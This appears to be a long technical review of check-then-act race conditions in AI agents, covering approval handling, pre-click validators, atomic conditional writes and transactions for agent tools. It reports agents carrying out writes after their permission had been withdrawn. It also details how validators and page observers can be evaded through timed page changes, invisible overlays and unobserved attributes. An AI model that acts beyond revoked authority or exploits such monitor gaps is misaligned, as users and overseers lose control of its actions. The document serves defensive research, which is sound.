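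Published designs handle late approvals differently. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the proposed action with all its details, lets the agent do other work, and resumes from the same point once a person approves. This guarantees that the software carries out the same action the person approved. But saving an account number that the agent looked up in the morning does not ensure that it is still the right one in the afternoon.

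*Right to History* (2026) describes a system that instead repeats all its checks when an action is approved after a wait, because the agent's status or permissions may have changed in the meantime. If nobody answers within a set time, the system treats the request as rejected. The repeated checks cover the agent's authority, so a developer would still have to add a comparison to detect changes to the target itself.

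Actions approved in a batch can also interfere with one another. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, all five models sent two writes to the same support ticket together, and a person approved both at version 7. The first write moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer applied. In all five cases, LangChain ran the second write anyway, while a check at the ticket service blocked it.

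The refusal is correct if the second change depends on the ticket's previous contents, but a nuisance if the person understood and wanted both changes. Larger batches waste more approvals. When 16 workers held permissions for the same version of one record, one write succeeded and the other 15 failed, and a longer expiry time made no difference. A person who wants several changes to one record should approve them as a single combined change, or approve each one after seeing the result of the last.

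An approval should also cover only one execution. If a payment request times out and the agent tries again, an approval that is still valid could let it pay twice. In *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), the software marks the approval as used before the action starts, so a retry or a second worker cannot use it again. The approval also ends if it expires or if the target, values or agent's plan changes.

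Software that continuously re-authorizes an agent's actions can tell the agent about a change as well as block the action. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, each model attempted 18 tasks twice, and permission or another necessary condition changed partway through each attempt. Without a notice, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of the 36 attempts by making a change it was no longer allowed to make. With a notice, it completed none that way, and GPT-5.6 Sol's count fell from 25 to 1. The smaller models improved less, with Gemma 4 31B falling from 34 to 10 and Qwen2.5-7B from 26 to 15. In most of Qwen's remaining failures, it sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could reach it.

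Every method except a fixed timer also requires someone to choose what to watch. Shajari cites an example from the security organization OWASP in which a purchasing agent gets authorization, the user's spending limit then falls, and the agent continues with the old authorization. Even a system that re-authorizes continuously would catch this only if it treated a change to the spending limit as a reason to check again.

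Stricter rules also send more requests back to people, who may pay less attention to each one. In Anthropic's study of permission prompts, testers refused a dangerous command less often after they had seen many prompts. People are likely to approve a second request just as quickly if it looks the same as the first, so it would help to show them what has changed, such as the claim's rise from $4,800 to $7,200. The software could also send fewer requests by asking for a new approval only when it cannot establish that the change is harmless.

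## Checking again just before the action

Warning an agent that its environment may change is easy but hardly helps. When Jiang and colleagues warned a browser agent that pages may change, it failed just as often. Lilienthal and Hong had a model rewrite users' requests to avoid the problem, and the number of vulnerable plans fell only from 55 to 53 of 66. A more promising defence is software that checks the environment again after the agent has decided what to do. This last check shortens the check-use gap but does not eliminate it, and the time that remains is called the residual window.

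### Sixty-six office tasks

Lilienthal and Hong built their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, from an existing set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, Slack and office software. They dropped the tasks that test prompt injection and those that need only one tool call, which left 66. They then reviewed the correct tool calls by hand and marked 56 of the 66 tasks as vulnerable because a later call relied on an earlier reading. "Vulnerable" here means that a change between the reading and the later call could cause harm, not that such a change occurred.

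They then tried three defences on an agent that used GPT-4o. One rewrote requests, turning "check whether file X exists, then open it" into "open file X, but only if it exists at that moment". But an agent with separate tools for checking and opening files still has to call them one after the other, however the request is worded. Lilienthal and Hong expect rewriting to help more with open-ended requests, which leave the agent more choice of tools.

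For automatic detection, GPT-4o read the descriptions of all the tools and marked every pair that could form a check and a later use. The software then watched the agent's calls for those pairs. It found 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it examined the correct sequences and only 14% when it examined the agent's own. A tool's description does not show whether a particular call depends on an earlier one. The detector seems to have raised no false alarms, because its reported accuracy scores (AUCs of 0.62 and 0.57) are what a yes-or-no detector gets if it finds 25% or 14% of the vulnerable tasks and flags none of the safe ones.

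When the detector found a marked pair, the software replaced the second call with a fused tool, which performs both steps without going back to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average interval between the two steps from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

The published logs show a weakness in this result. In one task, the agent had to find the channel where Alice asked about her coffee mug and reply there. The agent listed the channels, read the messages in four of them, and wrote a reply for the channel "random". The software then swapped in a fused tool that listed the channels again and sent the reply. The model had already chosen the channel and the words, and the log shows no comparison between the old list and the new one. If Alice had deleted her question while the model was thinking, the reply would still have gone out. The 0.07 seconds are counted from the second listing,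 which had no effect on the reply, although the agent based its decision on messages it had read earlier. A second reading helps only if the software compares it with the first or tests a condition on it.

With all three defences together, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. These percentages are shares of runs, whereas the study's figure of 56 vulnerable tasks is a count of tasks, so the two need not match.

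| Figure | Out of | How the researchers identified vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 56 tasks (85%) | All 66 tasks | By hand, from the correct sequences |
| 55 plans, then 53 after rewriting | All 66 tasks | By hand, from the agent's plans |
| 25% found | Vulnerable tasks only | Detector, on the correct sequences |
| 14% found | Vulnerable tasks only | Detector, on the agent's sequences |
| 12%, then 8% with all defences | All 66 runs | Probably the detector |

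The last row is an inference from the numbers. A detector that finds 14% of about 55 vulnerable runs flags eight, which is 12% of 66. The improvement to 8% would then mean it flagged about five runs instead of eight. Neither figure would include the dozens of vulnerable runs that the detector missed.

There is still little research on these defences. Rashidi's July 2026 survey of security for coding agents listed only two papers on this kind of flaw: the one by Lilienthal and Hong, and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues.

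### Watching a web page while the agent thinks

Jiang and colleagues' defence, which they call pre-execution validation, uses the browser's own change reports. It works in four steps:

1. When the agent observes the page, the software attaches two kinds of observer to it. One reports changes to the page's elements, attributes and text. The other reports changes in the size of visible elements.
2. While the model thinks, the observers add each change to a queue.
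3. Just before the click, the software reads the queue.
4. If the queue is empty, the click goes ahead. If it contains anything at all, the software cancels the click and alerts the user.

Because it requires *s*<sub>c</sub> = *s*<sub>u</sub>, this validator does not need to know the user's price limit or any other safety condition.

OpenAI's sample agent failed on all 14 of the researchers' tasks before they added the validator. Afterward, it never failed in ten runs of each task. The validator added less than 0.05 seconds to each cycle, which is little compared with several seconds of planning. It left a window of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click, 77 times shorter than a typical 10 seconds of planning.

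However, Jiang and colleagues counted harmful actions but not finished tasks or needless cancellations, so a validator that cancelled every click would also have a failure rate of zero. Cancelling is the right outcome on the ticket page because the price has passed the limit. But on the page with rotating advertisements, the user wanted to open advertisement A, and a cancelled click does not open it.

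The researchers also tested an attack on the remaining 0.13-second window. Their attacker, knowing that the agent usually thinks for 10 to 15 seconds, schedules a page change within that range. If every thinking time in the range were equally likely, a change at a fixed moment would have a 0.13/5 = 2.6% chance of landing in the window. The attack succeeded much less often, in 2 of 1,000 trials with a fixed time of 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 with a random time. Jiang and colleagues note that real thinking times do not always stay within such a range. Still, an attacker who succeeds 0.2% of the time and can try 500 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

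Both strategies require the attacker to guess when the click will come. On a malicious page, guessing may be unnecessary, because scripts can react when the pointer moves onto a button, and automation software often moves the pointer just before it clicks. A script that puts a new element under the pointer at that moment would make its change after the last check, a case that neither test covers.

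### What the page observers miss

The validator cancels a click after any change that its observers report, but browsers do not report every change that matters.

The size observer misses a button that moves down the page without changing size, because W3C's *Resize Observer* (2020), an early draft of the standard, does not cover an element's position. The CSS Working Group, which develops the standard, explains that transforms, a common way to slide or rotate elements, should not trigger a report either. Daniv (2023), a web developer, asked the group for a separate "PositionObserver" after repeatedly having to write custom code to track position. The validator often catches movement indirectly. For example, when a late-loading advertisement pushes a button down, the observer for the page's elements reports the new advertisement.

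That observer also has gaps, because Jiang and colleagues restrict it to certain attributes so that it ignores cosmetic changes. The attributes they name include link addresses and whether a control is hidden or disabled, but not "style", which can move or reveal an element, or "action", which holds the address to which a form sends its data. WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, stores this filter as a set of names, so a developer has to list each attribute to watch. Arhar (2025) found that, under the standard, an observer with a filter never reports attributes that belong to a namespace, which include link addresses in some vector graphics.

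| What changes during the gap | Does the validator detect it? |
|---|---|
| The text of a price | Yes |
| A late advertisement pushes a button down | Yes, through the new element |
| A script slides a banner by changing only its style | Not with the attributes named |
| A form gets a new destination address | Not with the attributes named |
| The contents of a frame from another website | No |
| An item sells out, but the page does not refresh | No |

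The frames matter because advertisements and payment forms often come from other websites, and the validator follows only frames from the same site. No validator that checks only the page can detect the sold-out item, because the true stock level is on the shop's server.

The two observers also differ in how quickly software can read them. JetBrains' *takeRecords* documents a method that returns changes to the page's elements as soon as the browser has detected them, even before delivering them. The size observer has no such method and delivers its reports when the browser next updates the page's layout, so software reading the queue may miss a very recent change. It also reports every visible element once when it starts watching. Developers have to discard that first batch, or the validator would cancel every click.

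### Three comparisons on the desktop

Desktop agents often have no page structure to watch, so Xu's validator takes a second screenshot just before the click and compares it with the one the agent used. It makes three comparisons in order and cancels the click as soon as one fails.

| What the validator compares | It cancels the click if | Harmless activity in Xu's tests | Attacks in Xu's tests |
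|---|---|---|---|
| A square of 160 by 160 pixels around the click | Similarity is below 0.92, where 1 means identical | 0.97 or higher | 0.54 for the small window, 0.63 for the full-screen warning |
| The rest of the screen | More than 0.2% of pixels have clearly changed | Less than 0.05% | 1.1% for the corner banner, 69% for the full-screen warning |
| The list of open windows | A new window has a word such as "alert" in its title | No alarms | Not needed |

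With Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent, the validator stopped the click in all 180 trials with a visible change. The first two comparisons were enough every time. The list of windows would not have revealed the small window over the "Place Order" button, because the attacker had opened that window earlier and kept it hidden, so it was not new.

The validator raised an alarm in only 1 of 45 trials with the invisible layer, and that alarm came from an unrelated browser animation that happened to change enough pixels.

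*Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes a similar problem that occurs without an attacker. In one desktop agent, the screenshot tool shows the target but not which window would receive the click, so the click can go to the wrong window. The study attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to tools that gave the agent evidence that did not exist, was out of date, or did not belong to the live target. It recommends checking such evidence against the live interface. A check just before the action can help, but not if it relies on the same incomplete tool.

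Software can also restore part of the expected state just before the action. *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) describes software that first brings the intended window to the front and sends the click only if this succeeds. It then takes a new screenshot so that the agent can see if something went wrong. The window check protects against clicking in another program that has taken over the screen, but not against a change within the right window, such as a new price. A click with no specified window goes ahead without the check.

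Xu ran 30 trials without an attacker and saw no false alarms. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If the validator wrongly cancelled a fraction *p* of harmless clicks, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 30 independent trials would be (1 − *p*)<sup>30</sup>, which is about 4% for *p* = 10%. The 95% upper confidence limit on *p* is 9.5%. At that rate, a task with 20 clicks would have about two false alarms on average.

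The validator's second comparison is also very sensitive. On a 1920 by 1080 screen, 0.2% is about 4,150 pixels, or a 64 by 64 pixel square. A moving advertisement the size of a desktop icon could therefore cause the validator to block a click anywhere on the screen.

### Pages that keep changing

Su and colleagues tested Xu's validator with other agents and on busier pages. It caused few problems on ordinary desktop tasks, where it cancelled 3.5 clicks per 100 steps. With the larger of two models, the agent completed 67.3% of these tasks with the validator and 66.3% without it. On 49 web tasks with changing pages, the validator reduced the same agent's success rate from 39.5% to 33.3%. The largest drop was on live dashboards, from 70.4% to 51.9%. Su and colleagues explain that comparing pixels cannot distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that makes the click wrong.

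These figures come from three runs per task, and the overall rate varied by about four percentage points between runs, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain. Su and colleagues also had a competing system to promote. But a drop would be expected from a rule that cancels after almost any visible change, and Zheng and colleagues found the same weakness in version checks on databases.

Repeated cancellations can stop an agent from acting at all. Suppose a page changes λ times per second on average, and the validator cancels the click if anything changes during the gap Δ. A click gets through with probability e<sup>−λΔ</sup>, so the agent needs e<sup>λΔ</sup> attempts on average. With Xu's average gap of 6.51 seconds and one change every five seconds, that is 3.7 attempts, or about 24 seconds. With one change every second, it is about 670 attempts, or more than an hour.

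Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that advertisements and other moving page elements will cause needless pauses with their validator too. They suggest that websites keep buttons stable and separate them from advertising. That would help, but websites that earn money from advertising may have little reason to do it, and attackers have no reason to.

Even a justified cancellation can backfire if the page keeps changing. Chen and Wang measured this with a task in which an agent must click a moving balloon.

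| How the balloon moves | Original click | New decision after a change | Updated click position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels per second | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 pixels per second | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One jump, then still | 0% | 99% | 100% |

At the slowest speed in the table, the original click would still have hit the balloon, but the agent missed every time it started over after detecting movement. The extra thinking gave the balloon time to move further. Starting over worked well only when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still.

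Updating the click position worked in all three cases and took about a thousandth of a second. However, the researchers had to write the update for each kind of task, and it cannot help when the action is no longer right. Reusing the monitor's approval of the original click is fine if the "Buy" button has moved down the page and nothing else has changed. But if the price has also changed, the agent would make a purchase that the monitor has not checked.

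Su and colleagues instead try to recognize which changes matter. Their system, NightWatch, uses a small vision model to monitor the screen while the agent thinks. Before an action, the model compares the target with the agent's screenshot and runs a few fixed checks, such as whether the same element is still there, whether something covers it, and whether a new dialog has appeared. If the model estimates at least an 80% probability of a problem, the software cancels the action.

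This check takes about 0.25 seconds. On the changing web pages, it reduced the share of targeted actions whose target area had changed from 15.9% to 3.6%. It cancelled an action in about 6% of steps. The agent completed 44.2% of tasks with the check and 36.1% without it. Unlike comparing pixels, the check made the agent safer without lowering its task completion rate.

The check covers only the target and new dialogs, so it could miss a ticket price that changes elsewhere on the page. Jiang and colleagues' validator would catch the new price if the page displays it as text, but it would also cancel the click if a clock on the page had advanced by a second. NightWatch cancels at most two actions per step so that a page that keeps changing cannot block the agent indefinitely. That limit is sensible for a game, but for a payment it would be safer to stop and ask the user.

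### How short gaps add up

For a single action, a residual window of 0.13 seconds adds little risk. If one relevant change occurs per minute, the chance that it falls within the window is about 0.2%. But each action opens a new window, so for a whole task the earlier exposure formula applies to the total length of all the windows.

Over 200 actions, the agent is exposed for 200 × 0.13 = 26 seconds in total. The table compares this with a 10-second gap and no last check. It also includes a 1.4-second window, because Su and colleagues found that Xu's validator took that long per click in their setup, although Xu had measured less than 0.1 seconds. A validator cannot detect changes that happen after it takes its new screenshot, so a slow check can still leave a long window.

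| Window per action | Total exposure over 200 actions | Expected changes at one a minute | Chance of at least one, at one a minute | Chance of at least one, at one an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 2,000 s | 33 | Almost 100% | 43% |
| 1.4 s | 280 s | 4.7 | 99% | 7.5% |
| 0.13 s | 26 s | 0.43 | 35% | 0.7% |

The shorter window cuts the expected number of unnoticed changes by a factor of 77, from 33 to 0.43. The chance of finishing the task without one rises from practically zero to 65%. That is a large gain for a check that takes a twentieth of a second, but the remaining 35% chance of at least one unnoticed change is still substantial.

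These figures assume that the last check detects every relevant change before it. For changes that a validator cannot detect, such as the invisible layer in Xu's tests, the exposure is still the full 10 seconds per action.

Most of the 200 actions are probably harmless, such as scrolling or opening a menu. If only five of them spend money or delete something, the exposure for those five totals 0.65 seconds. Even with one relevant change a minute, the chance of a change in that time is about 1%, compared with 57% without the last check. For one person's shopping, 1% may be acceptable, especially if the shop allows cancellations. A company that runs 10,000 such tasks a day would expect to miss about 108 changes daily if relevant changes come once a minute, or about two if they come once an hour.

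## Making the check and the effect one step

A last check can shorten the gap before an action to a fraction of a second, but these small gaps add up over many actions. To close the gap completely, the check must be part of the action. Computer scientists call an operation atomic if it happens as one step, so that no other change can come between its parts. To buy the concert ticket atomically, the agent would ask the shop to sell it only if it costs $600 or less. The shop would check the price and sell the ticket in the same operation, so the price could not rise in between.

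The agent's software cannot make the check and the effect one step on its own, however quickly it checks, because the shop's server holds the authoritative price. The web page in the agent's browser shows only a copy of that price, and the agent's screenshot is a copy of the page.

### Why checking a copy leaves a gap

The argument that only the owner can close the gap has four premises:

1. A copy shows the owner's state at an earlier moment, because news of a change takes time to arrive.
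2. The action takes effect at the owner, and it takes time to get there.
3. The owner can accept other changes during both delays.
4. The owner can compare its state and change it in one operation, without accepting another change in between.

Suppose the copy is 50 milliseconds behind the owner, and the action takes 30 milliseconds to arrive after the check. The check misses any change made in the 80 milliseconds before the action takes effect. A faster connection shortens this interval but cannot eliminate it. If the owner makes the comparison itself, neither delay matters.

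The third premise fails if the owner promises not to change its state. If a ticket shop holds a seat at a fixed price for ten minutes, for example, a check at the start of that period stays valid until the end. Locks and reservations work this way. They remove the need for the owner to make the last check, but they still require the owner's cooperation.

The fourth premise depends on how the owner is built. D'Agati and colleagues list five assumptions for a factory controller that compares version numbers, and the same assumptions apply to a shop or a database.

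| Assumption | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Only the owner writes to the state | Another program changes the stored price between the owner's comparison and the sale |
| The version advances on every relevant change | The price rises but the version stays at 17, so an outdated order goes through |
| The agent gets each value together with its own version | The agent sees the old price with the new version number, and the comparison succeeds |
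| The owner never reuses a version while an old request may still be waiting | The counter restarts and reaches 17 again, so an old order for version 17 goes through |
| The check and the effect happen in one operation | The price rises after the comparison but before the sale |

One of the researchers' test programs could reuse a version even without a restart, because its counter ran out of new values after about 327 seconds. This did no harm in the tests because commands expired much sooner, but an agent's action may wait hours for a person's approval.

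### Four standard tools

Programmers have several ways to combine a check with its effect. The simplest is compare-and-set, which changes a value only if it still equals an expected one. Suppose one seat is left and two agents both read the seat count as 1. Each asks the database to change the count from 1 to 0. The database carries out the first request and rejects the second, because the count is now 0. If both agents had written 0 without this check, each would have proceeded as if it had the last seat.

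The If-Match header does the same for web services. When a server sends a record, it can attach a tag that identifies the current version, such as "v17". An agent correcting a customer's address sends the new address with the condition "If-Match: v17". If someone else has edited the record in the meantime, its tag is now "v18" and the server refuses the update. Zheng and colleagues point to similar features in Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many computers, and in Amazon's DynamoDB database. The header gives full protection only if the server compares the tag and saves the record in one operation, because otherwise the record could change between the two steps.

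Optimistic concurrency control, which Kung and Robinson described in 1981, covers several records at once. It works on transactions, which are groups of reads and writes that succeed or fail as a whole. A transaction reads what it needs and prepares its changes privately, without locking anything. Before the changes take effect, the database checks whether another transaction has changed anything that this one read. For example, suppose an agent reads the price of a spare part and the remaining budget, then prepares an order. If another order spends part of the budget first, the database rejects the agent's order even though the price is the same, and the agent has to start over. The method is "optimistic" because it assumes such conflicts are rare.

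A program can open a file once, then check it and write to it through the same handle. To write to /tmp/X, for example, it opens the file, checks who owns the opened file, and then writes. This reverses the order in the xterm flaw, where the program checked the file before opening it. If the file's contents also matter, the program still needs a version or a lock.

These tools add little time compared with the seconds an agent spends thinking. In Zheng and colleagues' tests on the PostgreSQL database, a write that also compared versions typically took 0.10 milliseconds, and one that tested a safety condition took 0.19 milliseconds. The database's strictest transaction mode took 0.68 milliseconds and had to retry in every trial where another program had changed the record.

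### A warning from Linux

The check and the effect remain separate steps even if a monitor holds an action back to inspect it. Linux lets one program supervise another's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system. The supervisor works much like a monitor at the action boundary. When the supervised program makes a call, Linux pauses the program and notifies the supervisor, which can inspect the call and tell Linux to continue.

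But the Linux manual's *seccomp_unotify(2)* page warns that this feature "must not be used to make security policy decisions" about system calls. While a request waits for the supervisor's answer, an attacker can rewrite its arguments, such as a file path, so that the supervisor approves the old path and Linux uses the new one. The manual advises letting a request continue only if Linux itself or another security mechanism would block it after such a change.

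Linux also has filters that run inside its kernel, the core of the operating system. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, these filters avoid the race because they evaluate only the values in the request itself. They cannot follow a pointer, which is the address of a value stored elsewhere in memory. A request usually contains a pointer to a file's path rather than the path itself, so the filters are safe from this attack partly because they cannot read the path.

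An agent's monitor has the same problem as the supervisor when it approves a script that another program can still rewrite before it runs. To keep a changed script from running, the monitor would have to pass on the exact text it checked, or the software that starts the script would have to compare the script with the approved version.

### The last check in a factory

D'Agati and colleagues measured how much the location of the last check matters. In their conveyor example, where an operator may pause the line before the restart command arrives, the command goes through five moments:

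1. **Decision:** the planner decides to restart the conveyor.
2. **Validation:** a central service checks the command against its record of the factory's state.
3. **Last check:** the software consults that record again, just before it lets the command go.
4. **Release:** a gateway sends the command towards the controller.
5. **Effect:** the controller starts the conveyor.

The controller holds the line's current mode ("run" or "paused"), and the central record is a copy that lags behind it. The last check can run in a local cache near the gateway, in the central record, or in the controller. Checking a cache that never refreshed let through every outdated command. Checking the central record stopped every command made outdated by a change that had already reached the record, but the gap between check and release was typically 1 to 2 milliseconds on the main testbed and about 4 milliseconds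 on small embedded computers.

The researchers also tried an atomic check in the central record, in which the software confirmed that nothing relevant had changed and recorded its permission in one operation. The record then showed exactly which changes came before the permission and which came after. This order is useful for an audit, but the interval before the effect stayed just as long, because the operation didn't include starting the conveyor, which happened later and elsewhere.

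To test the whole path, the researchers wrote the pause directly into a simulated controller, between 0 and 200 milliseconds after the planner's command entered the system. The table shows how often the command took effect on a paused line.

| Last check | Main testbed | Wide-area network | Local wireless network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second look at the central record | 567 of 1,100 | 42 of 180 | 44 of 180 |
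| Atomic check in the central record | 569 of 1,100 | 37 of 180 | 51 of 180 |
| Controller tests the line's mode | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Controller compares the version | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 180 | 0 of 180 |

The overall rates depend on when the researchers chose to pause the line, so the length of the exposed interval is more informative. On the main testbed, the check missed at least half of the pauses made 6 to 16 milliseconds after submission. On the local wireless network, this interval ran from 20 to 40 milliseconds, and on the wide-area network it ran from 160 to 200 milliseconds, the longest delay tested. Earlier pauses usually reached the central record in time. Later pauses stopped the conveyor after it had started.

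Two designs removed the interval between the check and the effect, and both prevented every restart of a paused line. In the first, called an interlock, the controller tests whether the line is in "run" mode in the same program cycle in which it starts the conveyor. In the second, the command includes the version of the line's state at the last check, and the controller carries out the command only if that version is still current. The earlier tests with a pause and resume showed that only the second design also stops a command when the line has been interrupted and has resumed since the last check.

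The zeros follow from the design, as D'Agati and colleagues acknowledge. A controller that tests its own state in the same cycle cannot miss a pause it has already registered. The measurements for the central record are more informative because they show that a check a few milliseconds before the effect can still miss important changes. A test with OpenPLC, an open-source program for industrial controllers, gave similar results. Without a check in the controller, about one in six commands took effect on a paused line, while none of 180 did with either design. All these controllers were software with no physical machinery attached.

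### The cost of a broad version

A controller that compares versions can also reject valid commands. The researchers gave it three fast-changing variables besides the line's mode and sent it commands that depended only on the mode. With one version number for its entire state, the controller rejected most of the valid commands at the higher rates of change.

| Updates per second, all three variables together | Valid commands not carried out: one version for everything | Valid commands not carried out: version for the line's mode only |
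|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37% | 0% |
| 150 | 92% | 0% |
| 300 | 100% | 0% |

Commands took only 7 to 9 milliseconds from start to finish in this test. The earlier formula, 1 − e<sup>−λΔ</sup>, predicts failure rates of 40%, 73% and 88%, which are too low at the two higher update rates. The researchers attribute this to the central copy falling further behind as updates became more frequent. The narrow version gave the same protection against a pause and resume, so the broad one had no advantage for these commands.

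The researchers used a factory's production log to count how often a decision became outdated because a machine stopped being idle between the decision and its release. Within a minute, this happened to between 0.13% and 14% of decisions, depending on when the planner made them. Within an hour, it happened to between 5.4% and 43%. Moving the check into the controller is therefore most useful for commands that wait a long time or could injure someone, and less useful for a harmless command that runs at once.

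### Conditional actions for agents

An agent that changes a database can use the same approach. Its software can send "mark this snapshot as official if its validation status is still 'passed'" as a single request, and the database tests the condition as part of the write. A fused tool that reads the status and then sends a separate write is faster than two calls by the model, but the status can still change between the read and the write.

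Some conditions involve several records in one database. For example, two transfers can together exceed a shared budget even though each is within the limit. One solution is a global lock that lets only one action at a time go from check to effect. But if that action needs a person's approval, all other actions have to wait, or the system has to release the lock and check again later. Another solution is to write the budget rule into the database transaction for each kind of transfer, but changing the rule then means changing that code. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* proposes keeping the rules separate from the transaction code and having software work out which state each rule reads. The software then protects only that state until the transfer is complete.

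The harder problem is often that the agent's tools don't accept a condition. A tool that takes only a customer's name and a new address cannot send the version of the record that the agent read, even if the database behind it could compare versions. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, examined 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to software. Many carry the protocol's standard labels, but these labels give only rough hints about each call and cannot fully express the guarantees an agent would need, such as whether a service recognizes repeated requests or can hold an action until a later confirmation. A developer can add this information to each tool by hand, but other agents that use the tool through the standard interface will not receive it.

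### What browsers would have to add

Web pages have no equivalent of a conditional write. Jiang and colleagues explain that a browser treats an agent as just another source of clicks and keystrokes. The agent cannot freeze the page or attach a condition to a click. Their validator therefore has to check the page first and then click, which leaves a window of 0.13 seconds in which the page can change.

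They propose two browser features that could close the gap between the check and the click. The first would freeze part of the page, such as the area around a button. Scripts could not change that area, move it or put anything on top of it, but the rest of the page would keep working. The agent's software would freeze the area, confirm that it still matches what the agent saw, click, and then release it. The freeze would have to be short, because a page that stopped for the whole time an agent was thinking would be barely usable.

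The second feature is a click with a precondition. The agent would send the click with a description of its target, such as the element's identity, its position or a fingerprint of its relevant attributes. The browser would click only if the description still matched, and would otherwise report what had failed so the agent could look again. This is compare-and-set with the browser as the owner. It seems the better choice for most clicks, because it does not interfere with the page and the agent can take as long as it needs to think.

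Neither feature would make the ticket purchase safe, because the browser controls only the page and the shop sets the price. A freeze could even hide the problem, because the page would still show $500 after the shop had raised the price to $700. A click with a precondition would also succeed if the page had not yet received the new price. To protect the user's budget, the purchase request has to include the limit, and the shop has to enforce it. Stock exchanges already offer this with limit orders, which buy a share only at or below a stated price.

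### Actions with several owners

Many actions depend on facts held by different organizations or systems. Suppose an agent emails a supplier to confirm an order. The company's finance system holds the budget, a manager's approval is in another system, and the supplier knows whether the part is in stock. The mail server will send the email even if the budget, the approval or the stock has changed.

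D'Agati and colleagues reach the same limit in the factory. A command may depend on the line's mode, which the controller owns, and on the current recipe, which the production-planning software owns. The controller can check the mode as it acts, but it has only a copy of the recipe. The guarantee therefore covers each owner's facts separately. A guarantee covering all of them at once would need a transaction that includes every owner.

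A database's guarantees do not cover facts outside it. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that checks a vendor's safety certificate and then orders supplies. After the check, while the agent is still reasoning, the issuer revokes the certificate. The certificate file has not changed, so comparing its fingerprint finds nothing wrong, and the database accepts the order because none of its own records conflict.

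He and Yu propose protecting every fact behind the decision until the database has permanently saved the order. For outside facts, this means getting a promise from the owner, such as an agreement not to revoke the certificate for the next few seconds. Their prototype prevented all the conflicts in a set of 28 test cases and added an average of 3.22 milliseconds to each write. The delay is negligible, but the promise may be hard to get. A certificate issuer that has just discovered a dangerous product will not want to postpone a revocation while an agent places an order.

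Santos-Grueiro's design uses a weaker kind of promise, a short-lived permission that the approval service issues and the data service accepts. If the permission lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is at most ε seconds off, the write can happen no later than τ + 2ε seconds after the permission was issued. With a 60-second permission and clocks accurate to within one second, a write could go through almost 62 seconds after the owner withdrew the approval. To stop it sooner, the two services would have to communicate again before the write.

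Checking each owner's facts separately can also produce an approval that nobody gave. Santos-Grueiro gives an example with a support ticket. A manager approves a change at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and the manager approves the change again but withdraws this second approval, leaving the first one active. If software checks separately for an active approval and for an approval of version 8, it finds the first approval in one check and the second in the other. Both checks pass, although no active approval covers version 8. Each approval has to name its version, and the software has to test both facts on the same approval.

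### Transactions for agent tools

A group of actions can go wrong even if each action is checked correctly. Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent that books a trip with a budget of €1,500. To save time, it books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel. Each costs less than the budget, but together they exceed it. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user still pays for the flight but doesn't get the trip.

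Several research systems try to give agents something like a database transaction. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines the goal as making the effects of a group of actions visible only if all the required ones succeed, and otherwise reversing whatever the system can. This is harder for agents than for databases because an agent's state is spread over conversations, files and outside services, and the agent often discovers which of these it depends on only while working.

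Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, handle each action according to whether the software can delay or undo it.

| Kind of action | Example | What Atomix does at first | What it does if the group fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Reserving a hotel room | Carries it out | Cancels it, possibly for a fee |
| Can wait | Changing a local file | Stores the change | Discards the change |
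| Irreversible | Sending an email | Holds it back | Never sends it |

Atomix completes the group only when no earlier, conflicting work on the same resources can still arrive. It also cancels the group if another group has changed something this one read.

The researchers tested this with 500 emails that should not go out because the rest of the group had failed. Atomix sent none of them. A system that carried out every action and tried to undo it later sent 400, since nobody can take back an email. In a second set of 500, where the group had succeeded, Atomix delivered every email. Two other methods also sent no wrong emails but needed more code for each tool.

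Atomix depends heavily on the developer describing each tool correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email tool as reversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 wrong emails. In another test, the descriptions left out some of the resources the tools used, and agents broke the consistency rules 66 times in 200 trials.

Holding an email back also gives the facts behind it more time to change. Atomix can detect a change that another agent makes through Atomix, but it is not the only writer. If a colleague edits the customer's record directly, Atomix receives no notice. Developers can add their own check, which could reread the record just before the email leaves, but it would still be a separate step from sending the email.

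A group with two irreversible actions can be left half finished. Suppose an agent has to pay two suppliers. Atomix releases the payments one after the other, and if the second keeps failing, it can only report that the first has gone through. Mohammadi and colleagues write that no software above the tools can prevent this. Both payment services would have to support a protocol in which neither pays until both have confirmed that they are ready. Ordinary web services and mail servers do not offer this.

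Sometimes the agent cannot tell whether an action took effect. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of an invoice payment whose confirmation never arrives. If the agent pays again, it may pay twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid, and if it requests a refund, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. The payment service can solve this by giving each payment a unique number and refusing to process the same number twice. Here too, the owner performs the check in the same step as the effect, so the agent can safely repeat the request.

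No such check can cover other people's reactions. If an agent sends a supplier an offer and later withdraws it, the supplier may already have bought materials. Trofimov and Novikov compared six agent systems and list none as preventing this. The only general protection they identify is to control when outsiders can first see the offer, which for an email means holding it until the decision is final.

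## What happens between two checks

A shop that enforces the user's price limit during the sale leaves no gap between the check and the purchase. But the agent can still miss a notice that appeared and vanished while it was thinking, such as the warning in the ticket example that the seats had no view of the stage.

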